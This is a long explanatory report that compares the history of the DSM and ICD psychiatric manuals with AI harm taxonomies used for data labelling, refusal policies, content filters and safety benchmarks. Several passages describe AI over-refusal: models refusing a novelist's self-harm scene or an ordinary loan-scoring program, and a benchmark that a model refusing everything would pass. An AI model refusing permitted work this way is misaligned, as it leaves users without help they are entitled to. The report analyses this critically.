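# What the history of psychiatric diagnosis teaches about building AI harm taxonomies

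## Psychiatric manuals and AI harm taxonomies: what each classifies and what depends on it

An AI harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harmful request, output or event. Companies that build language models use these lists to label training data, decide what a model should refuse and score safety tests. Other groups use them to sort reports of AI incidents. Psychiatrists have been writing similar lists for much longer. The two main ones are the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) has published since 1952, and the mental disorders chapter of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Psychiatrists have tested, disputed and rewritten both several times, and people who write or judge AI harm taxonomies can consult that record.

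### The two psychiatric manuals

The ICD is the older of the two. It began in 1893 as a standard list of causes of death, as Seemüller recounts in *ICD-11 and mental disorders* (2023), so that countries could compare their mortality figures. In April 1948 delegates from 29 countries met in Paris and approved a sixth revision that put diseases and causes of death into one list. Marshall, in *The Sixth Revision of the International Lists of Diseases*, called the change revolutionary, and noted that the vote was unanimous and over before the end of the first day. The sixth revision was also the first to include mental disorders, according to Rief, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?*

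The current revision, ICD-11, came into effect on 1 January 2022. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries "at various stages of implementation". The metadata organisation Dublin Core gives the same total for May 2024, when only 14 of those countries had begun to collect or report data with the new codes. Germany plans its full launch for 2027.

The DSM grew out of American hospital statistics. Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, trace it to a manual that the US Census Bureau prompted ahead of the 1920 census. That manual listed 21 disorders, 19 of them psychotic, and most psychiatrists ignored it. By the 1950s the asylums, the Army, the Navy, the Veterans Administration and the prisons each had their own official system, and the APA set out to replace all five. The APA started from the ICD's sixth revision, according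 to Psychiatric News' *Efforts to Describe Mental Illnesses Continue to Make Progress* (2019). Rix (2026), in *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications*, adds that WHO and the APA both drew heavily for their manuals on a scheme by William Menninger, the US Army's chief psychiatrist in the Second World War.

The first DSM appeared in 1952. The second followed in 1968, partly to bring American categories closer to the ICD. Both gave short descriptions of typical patients. The third edition, in 1980, replaced these with explicit lists of required symptoms. A revision followed in 1987, then DSM-IV in 1994 and DSM-5 in 2013. The latest edition, according to the Merck Manuals, is DSM-5-TR, a revision published in 2022.

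The DSM has grown from 130 pages to more than 900. Counts of its disorders vary because the size of a taxonomy depends on what one treats as a category. Surís and colleagues count 106 disorders in the first edition, 265 in the third and 297 in the fourth. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, in *You Aren't In The DSM*, cites a different count of 228 in the third edition and 383 in the fourth, of which only 201 have defined criteria.

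Cooper describes the fairly regular form of a modern DSM entry in *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*. An entry lists the symptoms a patient must have, often says how long they must have lasted, and excludes cases where another condition explains them. Many entries also require that the patient suffer some harm, so that people who are merely odd don't qualify. Entries also include several pages of text after the criteria, on topics such as the disorder's usual course and cultural variation, though Cooper suspects that few clinicians read this text.

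Diagnoses from these manuals can affect people's money and liberty. American insurers routinely require a DSM diagnosis before they pay for mental health care. Schools may owe extra support to a child with a particular diagnosis, and a convicted person's diagnosis can affect where the state detains them. Researchers around the world recruit their subjects by DSM category. Rief and colleagues report that the ICD is more common than the DSM in clinics outside the United States, and in most countries a qualifying diagnosis entitles the patient to particular treatments that the health system would otherwise not provide. The United States uses both manuals, since Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, requires ICD codes for billing. Aftab argues that the DSM started as an aid to record-keeping and now has uses it wasn't designed for.

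### What a harm taxonomy looks like

No AI harm taxonomy has the standing that the DSM has in psychiatry. AI is closer to American psychiatry before the first DSM appeared in 1952, when several classifications were in use, though AI has more of them. A catalogue by the research institute Ai2, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, describes 26. Meta's taxonomy for its Llama 2 model has three broad categories, and the one Anthropic used to tag attacks on its own models has 20 labels, including "Other".

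OpenAI wrote one of the better-known harm taxonomies for its moderation filter, a program that screens text for harmful content. It has five primary categories: sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI's public documentation defines self-harm content as content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm, such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. The definition sets no minimum number of features and lists no exclusions.

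Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a teenager cuts herself. The scene may not promote or encourage self-harm, but it does depict it, so on a plain reading it belongs in the self-harm category.

- **Labelling.** Annotators read sample texts against the definition and mark which ones fit. OpenAI released a dataset with labels of this kind alongside its filter. Other developers use similar labels to train the model itself: BeaverTails, a dataset for making models safer, has self-harm among its 14 risk areas.
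- **Refusal policy.** The developer decides what the model should do when a request falls in the category. A person in distress may need a supportive answer and someone asking for methods a refusal. If the policy says only "refuse self-harm content", the novelist gets nothing. Researchers call this over-refusal: the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.
- **Classification.** A filter that has learned from the labels scores new text as it arrives, and the developer's software can block whatever scores too high.
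- **Evaluation.** Testers write prompts for each category and count how often the model responds badly. The safety company ActiveFence built a benchmark review on four categories, one of which was self-harm and suicide.

A mistake in the definition affects every later step. If "depicts" was the wrong word, annotators mark the novelist's scene as harmful, the filter learns to block it, and an evaluation that uses the same definition scores the block as a success. None of these steps can catch the error, because each applies the definition without testing it.

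A category's name is also a poor guide to its contents. OpenAI's definition of self-harm includes eating disorders. *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, another list in Ai2's catalogue, lists the promotion of eating disorders separately from self-harm. Llama 2's list puts both under "hateful and harmful activities", along with defamation and discrimination. Two models' scores on "self-harm" may therefore measure different things.

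Some harm taxonomies sort events instead of texts. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as any physical, mental or other damage that a system's use does to third parties. It divides harm into nine types, each with more specific harms beneath it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) maps more than 1,500 recorded incidents onto 66 harm types. In *Adding structure to AI Harm*, the think tank CSET wrote a general framework that each user must adapt to their own data, then adapted it for a public database of AI incidents. These taxonomies work more like the early ICD, producing counts that regulators and researchers can use to see which harms are common.

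### When a category removes a capability

A developer can also apply a harm category before training a model, by removing matching material from its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it without Moonshot's supervision, and Moonshot cannot recall it. The company therefore removed material related to cyberattacks, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

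Moonshot also trained a version of K3.1 Pro without the filter. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The filter therefore lowered the score by about a tenth. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, and the released version evidently kept most of the gain over K3 despite the filter.

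A filter like this requires someone to decide which documents count as cyberattack material. Some cases are hard to classify because a clear account of a software flaw helps both the attacker and the engineer who has to fix it. A wider definition would have removed more of what both need. The 9.5-point drop measures only the attacking side, so measuring any harm to defensive work would need a separate test. A user may get past an unreasonable refusal by rephrasing the request, but rephrasing can't recover information the model never learned.

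### Reliability, validity and kappa

Psychiatrists judge a diagnostic category by its reliability and validity, and both standards apply to harm labels. *Reliability* is the likelihood that different raters give the same case the same label. *Validity* is whether the category describes something real or useful, beyond the raters' agreement. For psychiatric diagnoses, Surís and colleagues frame validity as whether the criteria identify a coherent syndrome and whether that syndrome is what people assume it to be.

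A category can be reliable without being valid. Annotators could agree perfectly that every text containing the word "knife" is violent, and the label would still be nearly useless for finding threats. Agreement on a label can also hide disagreement about the case. Rix notes that two examiners could reach the same diagnosis from entirely different symptoms. Similarly, two annotators can both mark a message as harassment, one because of an insult and the other because of a threat the first missed.

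The usual measure of reliability is kappa, which corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Take two annotators who each read the same 100 requests and mark whether the self-harm category applies (the numbers are invented):

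| | B: self-harm | B: not self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: self-harm** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **A: not self-harm** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 80 = 90 of the 100 requests, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each uses the label on 15 requests. If they had applied it at random at that rate, both would have said yes to 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 of the requests and no to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which makes chance agreement 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

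Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. If the annotators had instead agreed on 45 positive and 45 negative cases and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so a raw percentage usually overstates agreement on a harm category.

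### Where the two enterprises differ

A psychiatrist classifies a person, who can answer more questions, return in six months, and be observed for a response to a drug. An annotator usually has a piece of text, often without the surrounding conversation, and no way to ask who wrote it or why. Incident reports contain a little more information, but the person coding them still depends on what somebody chose to write down.

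Applying a diagnosis also makes a different kind of claim from applying a harm label. A diagnosis is a hypothesis that something has gone wrong in the patient. DSM-5's definition of mental disorder requires a dysfunction in the processes behind mental functioning, and it expressly excludes political, religious or sexual deviance that does not result from such a dysfunction. A harm category needs no such exclusion, because it marks departures from a norm about conduct. Nobody expects research to uncover a hidden condition that all harassing messages share. But psychiatric criteria that require distress or impairment also involve a judgement about what is bad for people, and many harm categories involve a factual prediction, for instance that a set of instructions would help someone break into a computer. Evidence can bear on that prediction whether or not one accepts the norm.

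DSM-IV says that its criteria are for people with clinical training, who should not apply them "in a cookbook fashion". Harm definitions often go to contract annotators, or to a language model as part of its instructions. Neither can rely on years of supervised practice, so their labels depend more on the wording of the definition. However, a developer who uses a model as the rater can change a definition and relabel a whole dataset within a day, while Germany will have needed eight years from the adoption of ICD-11 to bring it fully into use.

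### Psychiatric names for AI faults

Nell Watson and Ali Hessami's "Psychopathia Machinalis" lists 32 ways in which an AI system can malfunction. Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* reports that they modelled its structure on frameworks such as the DSM and matched each malfunction to a human disorder. The malfunctions include "obsessive-computational disorder" and "synthetic confabulation", which is a model's habit of producing plausible falsehoods. The list classifies the supposed condition of the machine, so it differs from a harm taxonomy, with which it is easily confused and which classifies what people ask for, what the machine produces or what happens afterwards. A model with none of the 32 malfunctions could still write a convincing scam email on request.

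*A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) is closer to this report's subject. It classifies the risks of AI therapists, drawing on DSM-5, published research and expert advice. It uses the manual as a source of categories but does not study how psychiatrists built it or what went wrong. A published comparison between the DSM's history and the design of AI harm taxonomies is hard to find and may not exist. The evidence therefore comes from two literatures that developed separately, and applying a psychiatric result to a harm label is an inference unless a named work has already done so.

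## Choosing the purpose and scope of the classification

WHO published the mental disorders chapter of ICD-10, the previous revision, as separate books for different users. The 1992 clinical guidelines leave room for a doctor's judgement. The 1993 research criteria are deliberately stricter, so that scientists in different places can assemble groups of similar patients. The APA publishes a single set of criteria that clinicians, researchers, insurers and courts all use.

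When everybody uses a single text, they mean the same thing by "schizophrenia", but a change made for one group of readers reaches all the others. The editors of DSM-IV added the word "behaviors" to the criteria for paraphilias, a group of unusual sexual interests, because behaviour often brings these patients to a clinic. According to *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025), the change led some experts who assess offenders for the courts to conclude that a sexual offence alone was enough to show a mental disorder.

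Separate versions have a drawback too, since findings about strictly selected research patients may not hold for patients diagnosed more loosely in the clinic. The psychiatrist Harold Pincus proposes a compromise in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, a collection of commentaries. One stable classification would serve as a common reference. Each group of users could use its own alternative, but anyone publishing a study would also have to report how its patients fit the common classification, for instance that 70% met the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder. Pincus accepts that the common classification would then be designed for communication and usefulness more than for validity.

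### One loan program, four different lines

AI developers often reuse one taxonomy for several purposes. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), for example, turns a taxonomy drawn from laws and company policies into a safety test, and scores each model by how often it refuses. If a small lender asks a model to write a program that scores loan applicants, the request plausibly belongs in the taxonomy's category for automated decision-making. How to treat a request in that category depends on what the taxonomy is being used for.

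A refusal policy covering the whole category would be far too broad. Lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades, and the model should object only if this lender wants to use something such as the applicants' ethnicity. Training data need examples of both acceptable and objectionable requests, ideally in pairs that are identical except that one program uses repayment history and the other uses ethnicity.

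An evaluation needs clear cases, because a score means little if the graders can't agree on the right answer. It can leave out borderline requests, such as one for a program that scores people by postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity. A refusal policy has to cover that request, because some user will make it.

An incident record needs to define its scope by outcomes. CSET describes a Dutch tax authority system that wrongly accused thousands of families of welfare fraud and treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. The case belongs in the record whether or not anybody made an improper request. If a chatbot's developers used the same criterion for refusals, the chatbot would have to refuse every request for a scoring program that might go wrong.

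So one taxonomy can give these four uses a shared vocabulary, but each needs its own rule for what falls inside a category. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, went further and restricted how people may use its list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) limits the test to an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Companies that publish results may not train on the test data. They also may not study the topics within each category and tune the model to refuse them, since this could raise the score without making the model much safer. The benchmark doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because the group lacked the resources to assess them, so a model that refused everything would do well on it.

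### What may enter the DSM

Once the purpose is fixed, a builder needs a rule for what may enter the list. The APA's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder led to the general definition of mental disorder that the DSM has included since 1980. Besides a dysfunction, the definition has always mentioned harm to the patient (distress or disability), but how firmly it requires harm has changed. In DSM-III, a disorder was "typically associated" with harm. The next three versions dropped "typically", which made harm necessary. DSM-5 uses "usually associated", which makes harm optional again.

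DSM-IV also includes a harm test in most of its individual entries. This clinical significance criterion requires symptoms to cause "clinically significant distress or impairment" in the person's social life, work or another important area. Some cases fit this test badly. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives the example of a patient with schizophrenia who hears commands from God, functions well and feels no distress. The psychiatrist Assen Jablensky, whose objections Vacca and colleagues summarise, adds that clinicians' judgements of clinical significance have low or modest reliability. Jablensky would record disability separately from the diagnosis.

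Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, proposed the most discussed alternative in 1992. Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" analysis runs as follows:

1. Harm alone does not make a disorder. Illiteracy and a reading disorder can cause the same difficulties, but only the reading disorder comes from the failure of an internal mechanism.
2. A dysfunction is a mechanism's failure to do what natural selection shaped it to do. Whether one has occurred is a question of fact, even when nobody yet knows the answer.
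3. Dysfunction alone does not make a disorder either, because some failures do the person no harm.
4. Whether a condition is harmful is a value judgement, which depends on the standards of the person's culture.
5. A disorder is therefore a dysfunction that harms the person who has it.

*Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains what each clause of the definition guards against. Without the harm clause, any departure from a biological norm could count as a disorder, even in somebody who is neither suffering nor impaired, while a society could diagnose behaviour it merely dislikes if the dysfunction clause were missing.

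The third premise is the most disputed. The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that a dysfunction is sufficient for a disorder, and Boorse (2024) calls two of the distinctions Wakefield uses against this view "philosophic fantasies". Amoretti and Lalumera (2019), in *Harm should not be a necessary criterion for mental disorder*, also reject the harm requirement, but without adopting Boorse's theory. They point out that the DSM never defines distress, and that distress is often a normal reaction, as in grief. A harm requirement would also exclude some people who are plainly unwell, since someone with narcissistic personality disorder may feel no distress, and some people with a severe alcohol addiction function well for a time. Disability also depends on surroundings, so a dyslexic child with good teaching may not be disabled but is still dyslexic. Finally, a condition can count as a disease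 in the rest of medicine before it causes harm. An early cancer without symptoms is already a disease, and people would die if the definition excluded it.

Amoretti and Lalumera also use the example of Hans Castorp, from Thomas Mann's novel *The Magic Mountain*, who on one reading is content to have tuberculosis but surely still has a disease. Wakefield has a good answer. His harm clause, as quoted in *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*, means harm "as judged by the standards of the person's culture", and Castorp's culture dreaded tuberculosis. The example therefore works only against those who let the patient decide what counts as harm.

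The cancer example is harder for Wakefield. One answer is that a raised risk of suffering is itself a harm, which is how DSM-IV treated it. Amoretti and Lalumera object that medicine already has the separate notion of a risk factor, and that "potential harm" doesn't specify whose harm matters or who judges it. Another defence is to look harder for actual harm. Wakefield and Conrad do this in *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, replying to two other critics whose supposedly harmless examples included mild glandular fever. They argue that people do regard these conditions as harmful. This defence works as long as the harm is something beyond the dysfunction, because if every lost capacity counted as a harm, the harm requirement would exclude nothing.

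People who write AI harm categories constantly face the cancer problem. A request for ransomware has hurt nobody when it arrives, so a model could never refuse anything under a policy that required actual harm. Amoretti and Lalumera's distinction between types and tokens helps here. A type of request can qualify as harmful because requests like it tend to lead to harm, even if a particular token, such as the novelist's scene about self-harm, hurts no one. An incident record can be stricter and include only cases where harm occurred.

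### How four AI taxonomies admit categories

**MLCommons** defines harm, in words taken from an international standard, as a negative event or social development "entailing value damage or loss to people". A category could then enter its list by meeting at least one of three tests:

- The harm is an activity that countries widely recognise as illegal.
- It poses "particularly heightened" risks to society.
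- It poses "particularly heightened" risks to individuals.

The working group spent ten weeks on the taxonomy, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. It arrived at 13 categories. This version of the benchmark tests seven of them, and later versions changed the list.

Of the three tests, only the legal one relies on a standard outside the group's own judgement, but plenty of harm is legal. The other two tests could cover legal harms, but neither sets a threshold for how high a risk has to be, so the group could use them to justify nearly any choice. Four of the seven tested categories have "crimes" in their name or concern the sexual exploitation of children, so the published list leans towards crime. A chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to depend on it would fit none of the seven unless the conversation turned to something like suicide.

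**AIR 2024**, the taxonomy behind *AIR-Bench 2024*, relies on governments and companies to decide what counts as a risk. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They listed every risk named in the documents, merged those that differed only in wording, and grouped the results from the bottom up. The taxonomy has 314 specific risks in 45 categories, which are grouped into 16 broader categories and then into four. The researchers avoided using language models for this work in case the output contained fabricated content.

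The method makes each category traceable to a document, which most taxonomies don't do, but a single document is enough to add a category. The taxonomy includes accounting and government services, for example, although only Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned them. The method also has no way to reject a bad rule. Chinese regulation contributed risks such as "subverting state power", and the paper says that making companies avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. A developer who trained a model to refuse all 314 risks would enforce that censorship wherever the model is used.

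The omissions in AIR 2024 result from its choice of documents. It leaves out company policies that were too general, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. It also leaves out the frameworks developers use to track dangerous capabilities, such as those in biology, before deciding whether to release a model, because these frameworks don't prohibit users from doing anything. Harms that no legislator or company lawyer has noticed yet cannot appear in it either.

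**CSET** starts from recorded incidents instead of rules. Its framework counts something as an AI harm only if it has four elements: an entity, a harm that the entity suffered or could have suffered, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link is a factual condition, somewhat like Wakefield's dysfunction clause, except that the system need not have malfunctioned. CSET doesn't count a driverless train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 as an AI harm, because the cause was that staff had failed to set the brakes after maintenance. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software was slow to recognise a person walking across the road outside a crossing.

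The framework then divides harm in two ways. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a loss of privacy, which an outsider usually can't. It also separates harm "events", where the harm has happened, from harm "issues", where it could reasonably happen. A near-miss is an issue in which the harm was imminent. When a self-driving car runs a red light, the incident is a near-miss if a pedestrian has to jump clear and an ordinary issue if the junction is empty.

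These distinctions were harder to apply to intangible harm. When CSET adapted the framework to a public incident database, it recorded only three intangible types: detrimental content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. It left out psychological harm and had no separate category for privacy. It also stopped separating events from issues for intangible harm, because the line was unclear and the news reports seldom had enough detail. These choices are reasonable for a database that needs consistent counts, but anyone who uses the counts to judge the overall extent of AI harm will underestimate the harms that are hard to observe.

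In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that safety engineers, who have traditionally dealt with physical harm, should also assess psychological harm, partly because the methods for identifying it have improved. They would exclude systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, arguing that existing safety methods can't handle them. CSET's database has nearly the opposite scope, with a category for harm to democratic norms but none for psychological harm. Both scopes are justified by what is practical to assess, but they differ because the news reports CSET uses provide different evidence from a safety assessment.

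**The 66-type taxonomy** in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) relies on moral philosophy for its authority. The paper defines harm as any adverse effect on individuals, groups, systems or environments, intended or not. It groups the 66 types into 11 categories and checks the categories against 11 ethical theories, including utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and the ethics of care. For each category and theory, it records whether the theory condemns the harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions, or is neutral.

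Because none of the 121 ratings is neutral and none of the 11 categories failed the check against ethical theories, the check is weak evidence that the list is right. The categories came partly from existing lists of harms, so they cover things most people already think are bad, and it would be surprising if a major ethical theory gave no grounds for objecting to injury or fraud. A second test checked whether removing a category would leave some harms impossible to express, and every category passed that too. The philosophical grounding does help a builder notice victims that a company policy might ignore, such as ecosystems or the dead. It doesn't help the builder decide how serious an effect must be before it counts, which a refusal policy has to specify.

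### Whether a general definition settles disputed cases

Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, thinks general definitions of mental disorder have done almost nothing for psychiatry. In a passage quoted in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, he reports that he has read dozens of them and helped to write one, and that none had "the slightest value whatever". Conditions entered the manual "by accretion and practical necessity". AIR 2024 deliberately does the same by collecting the categories that policy writers have accumulated. Even Wakefield, quoted by Vacca and colleagues, concedes that "analyses of concepts rarely resolve boundary disputes".

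The best evidence on the other side comes from research on alcohol. Two American surveys using DSM criteria had estimated that 14% and 24% of people ever have an alcohol disorder. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* revised the criteria to follow Wakefield's analysis. A diagnosis now required both harm from drinking and a sign of dysfunction, meaning either withdrawal symptoms or an inability to stop. The estimates fell to 6% and 7%. Agreement between the surveys doesn't prove that the new criteria are correct, but Wakefield's general definition had exposed a fault in the old ones, which could count harmful drinking as a disorder without evidence that anything had gone wrong inside the drinker. The improvement still depended on translating "dysfunction" into two things an interviewer could ask about.

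A comparable success for an AI harm category is hard to find. CSET's annotators discussed a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so that viewers missed much of the match. The framework's definition doesn't make clear whether the fans and the referee were harmed or only annoyed and embarrassed. Emotional abuse of a partner clearly meets the MLCommons definition of harm, yet the entry for violent crimes excludes purely emotional harm, and none of the other crime categories lists it. Whether an annotator includes the abuse therefore depends on whether they follow the general definition or the entry.

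In each of these cases, a specific ruling would help more than a better definition of harm. A general definition is still worth writing because it can show that an entry is missing or that a criterion measures the wrong thing, as it did with alcohol. A bare list gives critics no reasons to test. CSET advises people adapting its framework to document difficult cases as worked examples alongside their definitions, and the case of the bald referee would be a good first example.

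## Writing definitions that different raters apply alike

Clinicians found the short descriptions in the first two editions of the DSM easy to use because they only had to judge how closely a patient resembled the text (Hasin, *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders*, 2003). But two psychiatrists could apply the same description to the same patient and reach different diagnoses. Researchers had been measuring such disagreement since at least 1949, and two 1962 studies examined it closely.

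### How often psychiatrists disagreed, and why

In Philadelphia, Aaron Beck and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 outpatients and choose diagnoses from the standard list. *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962) reports that the pairs agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of patients, a higher rate than in comparable studies. Agreement rose to 81% when both psychiatrists felt certain. It reached 82% when each could add an alternative diagnosis and any match counted, though allowing two diagnoses each makes a match easier.

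The same psychiatrists also rated how depressed each patient was on a four-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other 99% of the time. Random ratings would be that close about 63% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Still, it suggests that the psychiatrists often saw much the same thing in a patient but diagnosed it differently.

A companion study led by Ward looked for the causes of diagnostic disagreement. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) describes the method. One psychiatrist interviewed the patient, a second did so after a few minutes' rest, and the two then met to work out why their diagnoses differed. They attributed the difference to the classification in 62.5% of cases, to the clinician in 32.5%, and to the patient, who might have given them different answers, in 5%. Aboraya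 notes elsewhere that the study covered 40 cases, so those percentages correspond to 25, 13 and 2 cases. They also reflect the psychiatrists' own explanations, and the psychiatrists may have found it easier to blame the manual than their own interviewing.

Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who later led the work on DSM-III, sorted the causes of disagreement more finely. *Diagnostic Stability of Psychiatric Disorders in Re-Admitted Psychiatric Patients in Kerman, Iran* lists Spitzer's five:

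- The patient has changed between interviews.
- The clinicians see the patient in different episodes of an illness.
- They have different information.
- They interpret the same sign differently.
- They use different criteria for the diagnosis.

Better definitions mainly reduce the last of these. Two annotators who read the same finished conversation avoid the first three, so the wording of definitions probably accounts for a larger share of disagreement in harm labelling than it did in psychiatry.

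Differences in criteria could also distort national statistics. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* cites 1961 figures in which first admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while first admissions for manic-depressive illness were nine times as common there as in the United States. If these differences were real, they might have been a clue to the causes of the two illnesses.

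The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated whether patients in the two countries differed or only their diagnoses did. Gurland writes that the researchers gave patients in both countries semi-structured interviews, had psychiatrists rate videotapes, and examined case records systematically. In *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (1970), Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues traced most of the difference between New York and London to the hospital staffs. Surís and colleagues report that many New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in a London hospital.

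The patients themselves differed somewhat. John Cooper and colleagues compared consecutive admissions to one American and one English hospital. When the project's own team diagnosed both groups, the difference in their diagnoses shrank but did not disappear.

### From descriptions to criteria

A group at Washington University in St. Louis was already working on a remedy. In 1967 John Feighner, a trainee psychiatrist there, proposed reviewing the best research on diagnosis. In *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, Kenneth Kendler, Rodrigo Muñoz and George Murphy recount that six people, including Muñoz, met for about nine months. The group found the existing definitions too vague or incomplete for a review to be enough, so they began writing new ones.

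The group started with depression. A 1957 study by Cassidy and colleagues had required a change of mood plus six symptoms from a list of ten. The group dropped constipation, which is common in people with depression but also in people without it. They added guilt, because the old list was weighted towards physical complaints, and counted oversleeping as well as insomnia. The final rule for a definite diagnosis required five symptoms out of eight, a number nobody had tested. When a researcher later asked Cassidy about the original threshold of six out of ten, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right."

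Some of the other choices had better support. An earlier version of the criteria for alcoholism asked how much and how often people drank, which interviewers found hard to establish reliably. Researchers reviewed 96 people with the diagnosis and found that leaving out these questions didn't affect the diagnosis, so the new criteria omitted them. The group also left "lack of guilt" out of the criteria for antisocial personality disorder because it was too hard to judge. If annotators can't reliably see a feature in a text, a taxonomy builder can remove it, relabel a sample and count how many labels change.

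The St. Louis group published criteria for 14 disorders in 1972. According to Spitzer's *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, they improved on DSM-II by specifying which symptoms a patient must have and, in many cases, which symptoms rule the diagnosis out. Spitzer and the psychologist Jean Endicott then worked with Eli Robins, the group's senior member, on an expanded set covering 25 categories. They circulated these Research Diagnostic Criteria in 1975 and published them in a journal in 1978.

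The new criteria were also sometimes simpler. Under the Feighner rule, a definite diagnosis of alcoholism required symptoms from at least three of four groups. The Research Diagnostic Criteria had one list of 18 symptoms, and any three were enough. Agreement improved considerably, but the researchers had also introduced a standard interview to go with the criteria. Hasin points out that no single study can completely separate the reliability of a diagnosis from that of the interview used to make it.

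Spitzer used these precedents to persuade the DSM-III task force to write explicit criteria for nearly all of the manual's disorders. One member dissented, arguing that such criteria belonged only in research. DSM-III appeared in 1980, and its field trials reported much better agreement than the earlier studies.

### 227 ways to meet the criteria for depression

Most of these criteria are polythetic, meaning that a patient needs a minimum number of the listed features but seldom any particular one. Samuel Guze of the St. Louis group defended this approach by arguing that psychiatric disorders rarely have a single defining feature. The modern rule for major depression lists nine symptoms and requires at least five over the same two weeks. At least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven are changes in weight or appetite, changes in sleep, agitation or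 slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and suicidal thoughts.

To count the qualifying combinations, take every way of choosing five or more symptoms from nine, then subtract those that use only the seven non-core symptoms:

| Symptoms present | All combinations | With no core symptom | Qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
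| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **256** | **29** | **227** |

A rule that required all nine symptoms would allow only one combination and would miss most depressed people. A more flexible rule avoids this, but patients with the same diagnosis can then have very little in common. Suppose one patient has depressed mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another has lost interest in everything, sleeps 12 hours a day, feels worthless, can't concentrate and thinks about suicide. Each has five symptoms, but the only one they share is a change in sleep, in opposite directions.

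Under the rule, small disagreements near the cut-off can also change the diagnosis. If a patient has exactly five symptoms, two clinicians who disagree about one of them will disagree about the diagnosis, whereas a patient with eight would get the same diagnosis from both.

A polythetic harm category would have the same problems. If "harassment" meant any three features from a list of nine, it could include both a stalker's request for somebody's address and a request for schoolyard insults. Annotators might agree perfectly on the label, but a developer would want the model to respond to the two requests differently.

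### Criteria still need judgement, and raters may ignore them

In the philosophy of science, an operational definition is a rule that ties a concept to an observable fact, such as defining ice by the temperature at which water becomes solid. *The psychiatric interview* (Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas, 2012) argues that psychiatric criteria don't meet this standard. Deciding whether a delusion is "bizarre" or a person's self-image "unstable" requires judgement and experience. The same is true of "hostile intent" in a harm definition. An explicit list of criteria narrows what raters can disagree about, but they still have to interpret each item.

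Raters may also disregard the list. In a survey reported in *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, more than half of the clinicians said they had diagnosed schizophrenia in patients who did not meet the DSM criteria. About a tenth of those said it happened frequently.

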